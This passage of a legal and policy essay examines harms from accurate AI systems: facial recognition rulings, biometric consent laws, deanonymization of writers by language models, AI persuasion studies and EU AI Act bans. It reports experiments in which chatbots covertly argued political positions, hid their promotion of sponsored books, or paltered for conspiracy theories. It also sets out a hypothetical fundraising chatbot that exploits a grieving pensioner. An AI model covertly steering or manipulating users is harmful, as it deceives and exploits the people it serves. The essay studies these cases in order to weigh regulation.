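The two claimants in the 2026 case illustrate the two kinds of harm. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, suffered an error harm. He walked past a camera near London Bridge in February 2024, and the software matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch and often attends protests, feared that the cameras would deter people from demonstrating, which would be a competence harm.

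After they sued, the Met rewrote its policy and paid Thompson a settlement. The remaining claim concerned only whether the new policy left officers so much discretion about where to use the cameras that their decisions could be arbitrary.

Holgate and Farbey held that it did not. The policy allows police to use live facial recognition at hotspots for crime or missing people, in certain security operations, or where specific intelligence indicates that a wanted person is likely to be present. Rules limit who can go on each watchlist, and a senior officer must consider whether the deployment is proportionate, including whether it might discourage lawful protest. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) calls this assessment "a real and effective safeguard."

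The judges, Holgate and Farbey, expressly declined to consider the merits of using the technology to scan crowds. The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use it and raised no argument about proportionality. They also made no claim under the equality duty that had helped Bridges, and the judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted." Someone could still argue that a particular deployment, such as one at a peaceful march, was disproportionate.

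The bias argument had faded because the Met, unlike the police in *Bridges*, had a proper test of its software for bias. The National Physical Laboratory ran the test, and the claimants didn't challenge it. A force can answer an objection about errors by testing its software and raising the threshold, but neither step would answer Carlo's objection.

The policy's limits on where police can use cameras are looser than they sound. A small area counts as a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its police district. Between 25 and 50 percent of small areas could qualify, depending on how many meet both tests. Police may also place cameras on access routes within about 300 meters of a hotspot. The judges refused to admit an expert's reports on how much of London the policy covered, because the reports did not help to decide a point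 of law.

The judges wrote that once a watchlist can locate some people, adding others to it intrudes "no more or less" on the innocent. This is hard to accept, because it is true only for people whom the software does not wrongly flag. In the laboratory results the judges cite, a list of 10,000 produced about ten times as many false alerts as a list of 1,000, or about 17 instead of two among 100,000 passers-by.

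They also gave little weight to the scanning of people who aren't wanted, partly because the police have no interest in them "save for unintended errors." On that view, the intrusion shrinks as the technology becomes more accurate. It would be different if the police kept the data. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal regarded automatic deletion as crucial. The court in the 2026 case refused to speculate about permanent cameras or links to ordinary CCTV networks.

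### A planned British law

Those developments are getting closer. The Croydon cameras were fixed in place, and the Met planned further deployments in the West End and Soho, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). In November 2026, 100 Met officers were testing handheld devices that scan a person's face without consent (Big Brother Watch, 2026). Officers choose whom to scan with these devices, so the judges' point that the police have no interest in most passers-by doesn't apply.

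The Home Office announced plans for a specific law on November 4, 2026. It wants independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a new watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The law would also require police use to be proportionate and "intelligence led," meaning that officers believe wanted people could be in the area. Bias testing addresses errors, while the other requirements could also limit an accurate system. But in a city of about nine million, wanted people could be almost anywhere, so the effect of the "intelligence led" requirement depends heavily on how much evidence officers need.

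The Home Office's fuller response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), extends the plan to other public bodies and similar technologies. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed it. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he calls live facial recognition intrusive and in direct conflict with fundamental rights, and he doesn't make this depend on its accuracy. He also asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new watchdog will have enough resources. As of his November 17 statement, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

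### Errors and consent in American law

The Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was mainly about errors. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged in 2023 that the system had generated thousands of false matches, more often in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. In one five-day period, the system matched one image in its database to people in more than 130 stores, from New York to Seattle.

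Under a settlement, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it returns to the technology, it must notify customers, test for errors and bias, and stop using it if it can't control the risks. The order provides some protection against harm from accurate systems, but a store whose system made no mistakes would have avoided most of the FTC's allegations.

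Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to tell people in writing that it is collecting a scan of their face geometry, explain why and for how long, and obtain a written release. These requirements apply even if the scan later identifies people correctly. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the state's supreme court held that they don't have to show any injury beyond the violation itself.

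This law was effective against Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photos from websites to build a search engine for faces. The claim was that Clearview had never asked for consent, so its strong results in NIST's accuracy tests were no defense. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to the police in Illinois for five years.

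Consent law also has large gaps. The Illinois act exempts government agencies, so a police force running its own cameras doesn't need anyone's permission. Consent is also a weak protection when an employer or landlord can insist on it. In a separate class action, Clearview had too little cash to pay a large settlement, so in 2025 a judge approved a deal giving the class a 23 percent stake in the company's value. Oddly, the people whose photos it collected will receive more if the company does well.

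### The EU's bans and their exceptions

The EU AI Act bans two uses of face recognition no matter how accurate they are. Article 5(1)(e) forbids AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. It has no exception for the police. The ban took effect in February 2025, but European regulators had already used data protection law against Clearview. The Dutch authority, for example, fined the company 30.5 million euros in 2024.

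The wording still leaves some practices uncovered. Collecting photos of one named suspect is not untargeted. A police officer who only searches an existing database arguably doesn't create or expand it, although data protection law may forbid the search.

Article 5(1)(h) bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

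- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a country must first pass a law allowing such use. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in an emergency the police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours.

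Much of what the Met does would be illegal under these rules. Its watchlists can include people suspected of theft, property damage or immigration offenses, and the EU's list does not cover the ordinary forms of these offenses. It would also be hard to justify stopping 86 registered sex offenders at a carnival to check whether they were complying with their conditions. A search for a missing child could be allowed in principle.

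The ban covers only real-time use by or for law enforcement. A shop that scans its customers falls under data protection law instead. The ban also does not cover police who film a march and search the footage days later, although police may not wait a few minutes just to avoid it. The AI Act treats later searches as high-risk, requires authorization for many of them and forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime. The EU has postponed those requirements, along with other high-risk rules, until December 2027.

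### Identifying people by what they write

AI can now use people's writing, as well as their faces, to help identify them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models Reddit posts and asked them to infer personal details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues identified people from their online posts, rather than only guessing details about them. They took users of the forum Hacker News whose LinkedIn profiles were known, and removed direct identifiers from their posts. A language model extracted clues about each writer, a search system found likely profiles, and a model compared the best candidates. When set so that 90 percent of its answers were right, the method identified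 up to 68 percent of the users. The best older method identified almost nobody at the same accuracy.

At these rates, the method would correctly identify 680 of 1,000 such writers, misidentify about 76 and give no answer for 244. A person wrongly named might lose a job over someone else's posts. A rule requiring fewer errors would help that person, but a whistleblower or abuse victim among the 680 would be in danger because the identification was correct.

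Laws written for facial recognition mostly don't cover identifying people by their writing. The Illinois act expressly excludes "writing samples" from its definition of biometric identifiers. The EU's ban on scraping covers only facial images, and its ban on real-time identification applies to physical places, not online forums.

General data protection law is more useful here. In the EU, posts under a pseudonym are personal data if someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify the writer, so the law protects more writing as models get better at identifying writers. A company that unmasks forum users would need a legal basis. But the law exempts purely personal activities, and a stalker who uses a chatbot to identify someone may try to rely on that exemption, at least until he publishes what he finds.

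## Which rules apply to an AI that is very good at persuading people?

Language models that can identify who wrote a post can also change what people think and do. Some of the resulting harm comes from false claims, which the law has long dealt with. But a chatbot whose statements are all true can still persuade someone to make a decision they regret, and few rules cover that.

### How persuasive AI is

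In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, a common worry among legislators, added less than half a point on average.

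*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI. The AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The debaters were still behind after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and pace, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides.

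In the last experiment, either an AI or canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months, but this doesn't undo donations people have already made.

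### Covert persuasion in everyday use

The participants in these studies had agreed to a conversation on a set topic, which is not how most people use chatbots. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

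The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

The covert chatbot had a smaller effect than the open conversation partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered the topic. Using the covert chatbot raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so even on those who heard it, the effect was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

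The comparison also favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. The comparison is still reassuring about elections, because a company that wanted more influence would have to argue more often or more forcefully, and users already rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

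Covert persuasion works much better when the user has asked for advice on what to buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog where a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2 percent did. When the chatbot also had to hide what it was doing, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book, and few participants could tell which books it had promoted. Someone who has no strong preference between two novels is probably easier to steer than someone with a settled view on welfare.

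Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence yet that AI persuasion works outside studies. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt dramatic claims about elections, but a weaker reason to dismiss commercial persuasion, because the companies that run shopping chatbots hold most of the evidence about it.

### What remains when every claim is true

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent accurate, but the more persuasive setups were usually less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive setups made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, while the average setup made 5.6, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. The most persuasive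 setups therefore made roughly 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9, but also 15.5 true ones instead of 4.7.

Part of the harm therefore comes from errors, and a rule against false claims would reduce it. But falsehoods don't seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more convincing. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well. Participants were also hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. A model that made the same number of claims, all true, would probably be about as persuasive.

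In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which the conclusion is usually false. They had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told the model to use only accurate information, the share of false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points. One reason was that in about 15 percent of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead.

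Costello and colleagues attribute much of the remaining effect to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A chatbot might truthfully describe secret experiments the US government once carried out on its citizens, and leave the user to conclude that aircraft are now spraying people with chemicals.

Under the zero-error test, the false belief that paltering creates can be either kind of harm. It is a competence harm if the chatbot only has to get each sentence right, and an error harm if the chatbot also has to leave the user with a correct overall impression. Many decisions, such as whether to support a basic income or give to a charity, are not questions of fact, so harm from truthful and balanced persuasion about them is a competence harm.

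### A truthful appeal under the EU's ban

Suppose a company in the EU uses a chatbot to raise money for a genuine children's charity. The chatbot introduces itself as an AI fundraiser and says only true things. Erik, who is 74, tells it that his son died of leukemia. The chatbot has learned from earlier conversations that bereaved parents give more after hearing about a child who survived, so it tells him about one. He gives 6,000 euros, most of his savings. That winter his boiler breaks and he can't afford a new one.

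Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, could prohibit this. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain what a regulator would have to show. They are not binding, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes on its page *Prohibited practices*. The company is clearly using an AI system, so the regulator would have three elements left to show.

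The rule applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Erik could read every word, so nothing was subliminal. Deception involves false or misleading information, and the European Commission points out that even accurate information can mislead, depending on how a company presents it. But the story didn't mislead him about the charity. The best argument for applying the rule is that the technique was manipulative. In the guidelines' example, which doesn't require a false claim, a system tailors "highly persuasive messages" to someone's personal data or exploits their vulnerabilities, to the point of causing significant harm.

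In its guidelines, the European Commission writes that neither the provider nor the deployer has to intend harm, and that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone wanting it to. The company therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that the chatbot had discovered the effect of survivor stories on its own. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause significant harm, which seems wrong.

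The technique must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, causing him to do something he wouldn't otherwise have done. Every successful appeal changes a decision, so the case depends on the impairment. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion has to go beyond "lawful persuasion," which Privacy World describes as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. Erik knew that he was talking to a fundraiser and could have refused. But the European Commission says a person needs to understand, among other things, how the system might affect his behavior, and Erik didn't know why the chatbot had chosen that story.

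Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Losing most of his savings probably qualifies, but a gift of 20 euros wouldn't. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effects on each person must also be significant. If a million people each gave 20 euros and later regretted it, the ban probably wouldn't apply, even though they would lose 20 million euros in total. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Bridges* when it refused to add up the small effects of facial recognition on many passers-by.

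The harm requirement also excludes most political persuasion. The main harms the European Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a voter who changes her mind about basic income suffers none of them. Separately, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to address the risk of large-scale manipulation.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if the system uses no manipulative technique and makes only true claims. Grief isn't a listed vulnerability but age is, so the company would be more likely to breach the article if it had chosen Erik because people his age find it harder to say no.

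### The same appeal under US deception law

Erik would have a weaker case in the United States, because the chatbot told him nothing misleading. It might have misled him by omission if, for example, it had said that 50 dollars pays for a blood test without saying that the company keeps most of each gift. The FTC's theory of suppressed accuracy wouldn't help him either, because the chatbot suppressed nothing.

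The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which don't have to involve a misleading claim. But it must show that the practice caused substantial injury, that people could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The company would argue that Erik could have avoided the injury by closing the window.

Small changes to the facts make a large difference. These are likely outcomes, since no court has decided such a case:

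| Change to Erik's case | EU Article 5(1)(a) | EU Article 5(1)(b) | US deception law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Arguable | Unlikely to apply | Not deceptive |
| He gives only 20 euros | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Not deceptive |
| The chatbot falsely says that another donor will match his gift | Stronger case | Unlikely to apply | Deceptive |
| The chatbot claims to be a human volunteer | Stronger case | Unlikely to apply | Probably deceptive |
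| The company targets older people because they find it harder to refuse | Arguable | Probably applies | Not deceptive |

A company can often satisfy deception law by disclosing what it is doing, but disclosure may have little effect. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain books and labeled those books "Sponsored." Even so, 55.5 percent chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2 percent without the warning. Telling people that a message comes from AI may do even less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels had no effect on how persuasive the messages were, although most participants believed the labels.

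### Rules about dependence

Some newer rules address how attached people become to a chatbot, whether or not its statements are accurate. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for handling talk of suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

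The law does less about dependence than readers might expect from a law on companion chatbots. An early version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards, like those of slot machines, or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that provision. The law doesn't require a chatbot to remind an adult who talks to it for ten hours a day to stop, and it wouldn't prevent the companion from asking Erik for money.

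In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed stricter rules for services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, providers may not design services with the goal of addicting users or replacing their social lives. They must assess how dependent users are and intervene if someone shows signs of addiction. They must also send a reminder to anyone who uses a service for more than two hours without a break, and they may not obstruct a user who wants to leave an emotional companion.

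The draft also bars services from inducing "unreasonable" decisions through methods such as algorithmic manipulation or emotional traps. If the fundraising chatbot had a human-like personality, this rule would fit Erik's case better than any of the Western rules, because it applies even without a false claim or a listed vulnerability. But it lets officials decide which decisions are unreasonable, and a government could use that power against a chatbot that persuades people to criticize the government.

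EU law can cover dependence too. The European Commission's examples of psychological harm include a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behavior. Unlike the lawsuits over addictive design, all of these rules can apply before anyone has been hurt.

### Is it harmful to persuade people with the truth?

Many people would deny that Erik was wronged. He heard true things about a good cause and gave money to it, as people do after reading a moving letter from a charity. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which relies on deception. On this view, a better persuader just gives people better reasons.

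Limits on persuasiveness would also prevent some beneficial uses. In the same experiments where a model promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had a model argue against them, and belief in them fell by about 12 points. A law that restricted chatbots for being too convincing would also apply to that model, and presumably to one that helps people stop smoking.

In the United States, such a law would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Vermont restricted drug companies' use of records of what each doctor prescribed, which sales staff used to tailor their pitches. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law, holding that speech can't be suppressed out of fear that it might persuade people. Charities have even stronger protection. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court treated requests for donations as fully protected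 speech and struck down a rule requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money reached the charity.

American law allows some limits on truthful persuasion, mostly in commerce. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of a lawyer who signed up two young crash victims as clients, one of them in her hospital bed. The Court did not require proof that he had misled them, because a skilled advocate who presses an injured person for an immediate answer leaves that person little time to reflect. The FTC also gives people three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales, even if the salesperson was honest.

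A similar right to cancel large gifts made during a conversation with an AI would help Erik without restricting what a chatbot may say, but it probably wouldn't help everyone. When Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored and let them swap their book for a dollar, the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, possibly because those participants really liked their books.

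### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. An older idea, as Müller (2020) puts it in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, is that manipulation undermines rational choice. Some legal scholars draw a similar line. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*, the researcher Théo Antunes defines persuasion as convincing someone "through logical reasoning." This definition is too narrow if it makes every moving story manipulative, since sympathy for a sick child is a good reason to donate.

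It is also hard to say whether AI persuasion engages people's reason. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuade by making many claims, but their data don't show why this works. Perhaps each claim gives people another reason to agree, or makes it more likely that they find a reason that matters to them. But people may also take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without thinking about any of them. The first two explanations look like ordinary persuasion, while the third is closer to a trick, even if every claim is true.

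Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. This definition explains what is wrong with a chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books. It gives an awkward result in the basic income experiment, where the covert chatbot counts as manipulative but barely changed anyone's mind, and the far more effective open chatbot does not count as manipulative. Erik's case lies in between, because the chatbot's purpose was open but the reason it chose the story was hidden.

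Robert Noggle proposes a different test. A manipulator tries to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that are faulty by the manipulator's own standards, for instance by making them more afraid than the facts justify. Paltering is clearly manipulative by this test. The survivor's story is not if Erik's sympathy was appropriate, but it may be if the chatbot made the charity's need seem so urgent that he forgot about his own.

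Michael Klenk's account of manipulation is the hardest on AI. He argues that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons. This fits one method in the 2025 experiments quite well. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. The system then generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. It might send an excellent argument, but only because that argument was likely to persuade.

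Klenk's test would be easier to enforce than one that depends on what went on in Erik's mind. A regulator could ask the company how it trained the chatbot and what it rewarded the chatbot for. If the only measure of success was the size of the donation, that would be good evidence of manipulation, even if everything the chatbot wrote was true. But many human fundraisers also choose their stories by what brings in the most money, so lawmakers who adopted this test would have to explain why it applied only to machines.

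## Which other bans and liability rules reach a system that works as designed?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited AI practices, including manipulation, and contains the limits on facial recognition described earlier. Most of its other bans concern what someone does with a prediction, so they can apply however accurate the prediction is. Privacy law also restricts some uses of true information. Liability law can make a company pay for harm after it happens, though often only if its product was defective.

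### Bans on scoring and prediction

Article 5(1)(c) prohibits social scoring, in which an AI system evaluates people over time based on their social behavior or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavorable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behavior, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. It covers companies as well as governments.

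The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of an insurer that obtains spending data from a bank and uses them to set life insurance premiums. Even if the insurer showed that people with certain spending habits die younger, the article's ban should still apply, because it depends on whether the contexts are related, not on whether the data predict well. But the Commission describes some prohibited data as having "no apparent connection or relevance" to the purpose, and the insurer could argue that a strong correlation counts as relevance.

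The ban on disproportionate treatment is clearer. A city might withdraw benefits from residents partly because they return library books late. The penalty would be excessive even if the record of late books were perfect, so this is a competence harm.

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime. Recital 42 bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour." That objection applies even to accurate predictions, because the person hasn't yet committed the predicted crime. It is also hard to define a perfect prediction. If police visit a man because a tool predicts that he will commit a burglary, and he never does, nobody can tell whether the visit stopped him or the tool was wrong.

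The word "solely" narrows this ban considerably. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. They can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact, because the European Commission expects anything beyond the profile to be "real, substantial and meaningful." The ban covers predictions about individuals, so it generally doesn't apply to a tool that predicts which streets will have burglaries.

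Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. These systems, too, do more harm when they are more accurate. The hiring tool that screens out future union members would violate the ban if it analyzed video interviews, but not if it analyzed résumés.

### Would the ban on emotion recognition survive an accurate system?

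Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is unusual because its official justification is partly that these systems make errors.

The European Commission's *Recital 44* begins with "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. EPIC, a US privacy group, goes further in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act*, arguing that reading emotions from outward signs is probably impossible. People often show feelings they don't have, for example by looking calm when angry to avoid a conflict. The recital also says that the systems are intrusive and that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor.

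If a company built a system that always identified emotions correctly, the scientific objection would disappear, but the ban would still apply because Article 5 has no exception for accurate systems. The objection about intrusion would become stronger, because the system would reveal feelings that a less accurate one might miss, such as a clerk's hidden anger at her manager.

The ban's scope fits the concern about power much better than the concern about accuracy, as these examples based on the European Commission's guidelines show:

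| Use | Banned by Article 5(1)(f)? |
|---|---|
| A call center tracks its employees' anger | Yes |
| A call center tracks its customers' anger | No |
| Someone chooses a language app that reads her emotions | No |
| A school requires its students to use that app | Yes |
| An employer looks for signs of burnout | Yes |
| An employer measures boredom in people handling dangerous chemicals | No, if strictly necessary for safety |

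A call center could use the same software, with the same error rate, on employees and customers. The safety exception would also be odd if unreliability were the main reason for the ban, since mistakes about safety can do the most harm. Caso (2025) criticizes this mismatch in *In the name of security (against science)*. Given the doubts in recital 44, he thinks the EU should not have limited the ban to such narrow cases.

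An accurate system might still weaken political support for the ban. The Commission has to review the list of prohibited practices regularly, and a vendor with excellent test results could ask for a new exception. Legislators who had relied on the scientific objection would then have to decide whether the imbalance of power was enough to justify the ban.

Vendors may not need to wait for a new exception, because the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes how someone types but not what they write. An employer could use a language model to infer from staff messages who is angry. That might well be more accurate than watching faces, and it would give the employer just as much power over the staff. The ban wouldn't apply, though data protection and employment law still might.

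### Bans on realistic intimate images

From December 2, 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, the amendment followed a scandal and pressure from 57 members of the European Parliament.

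The first ban excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, so a program that draws people badly is less likely to violate it than one that draws them well. A fake nude image of a woman is false because she never posed for it, but the software did what its user asked, so the harm is a competence harm when judged against that request. Labeling the image as fake would correct the false impression, but the ban would still apply because she didn't consent.

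A provider violates the bans by marketing a system intended to generate such material. It also violates them by marketing a general image generator if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Users violate them only if they use a system to generate the material. The European Union expressly allows companies to develop the technical ability to generate such images, so the duty applies to what they release and how they safeguard it. The law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

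### Acting against a system that follows the rules

Article 82 of the AI Act lets authorities act against a high-risk system even if it meets all the Act's requirements, so the article can apply to harms that nobody thought to ban. The EU borrowed this idea from its product safety law.

Suppose the union tool goes on sale in 2028. Its provider has examined the data for bias, declared the tool's accuracy and completed all the paperwork, but the tool still correctly picks out future union members. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, the procedure would be:

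1. The national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, evaluates the tool and consults the public body that protects the relevant fundamental rights.
2. If it finds that the tool complies with the act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company to remove that risk. It may set a deadline.
3. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU.
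4. The authority's government informs the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission consults those involved, decides whether the measure is justified and may propose a different one.

None of these steps requires the tool to have made a mistake. But most chatbots aren't high-risk systems, so Article 82 doesn't cover them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82* gives August 2, 2026 as the start date, but the high-risk rules have been delayed, so authorities will probably have few systems to apply it to before December 2027.

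The act also borrows its idea of "risk" from product law, where a risk must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. A police force could argue that losing some anonymity is acceptable for a camera whose purpose is to identify people. Even if the authority disagreed, it would be hard to remove the risk and keep the camera. Article 82 doesn't mention withdrawal, although its phrase "all appropriate measures" could presumably include it.

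Nobody can use Article 82 to obtain compensation. People can complain to the authority, and the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* calls such complaints essential to enforcement, but the authority decides what to do about them.

### When true information is off limits

The purpose rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful against accurate systems than the regulation's requirement that personal data be accurate. An organization that collects personal data for one purpose generally may not use them for an incompatible one. Suppose an electricity company records a household's hourly consumption for billing. A model correctly infers from these records that the customer has stopped going to work, and the company sells this information to a lender. The accuracy requirement doesn't help the customer, because the inference is true,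 but the purpose rule does. The company could get around the purpose rule by obtaining her consent, and many companies describe their purposes so broadly that almost any later use seems compatible.

EU law can also make true information harder to find. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, the notices still appeared when people searched for his name on Google. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name when the information is no longer relevant, even if the page is true and lawful. The newspaper could leave the notices online. This right to delisting does not apply when the public has a strong enough interest in the information, as it may with a politician's record.

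Delisting deliberately makes a search engine less complete. A chatbot trained on the newspaper's archive could undo its effect by answering a question about the man's debts. It is less clear how the right to delisting applies to facts a model learned in training, since there is no link to remove.

American law protects true information more strongly, but most states let people sue over the disclosure of private facts. The disclosure must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the public must have no legitimate interest in it. Truth is a defense to defamation, which concerns false statements that damage someone's reputation, but not to this claim. If a company published a list of people whose searches suggested that they had HIV, those who had it could sue over private facts, and those who didn't could sue for defamation.

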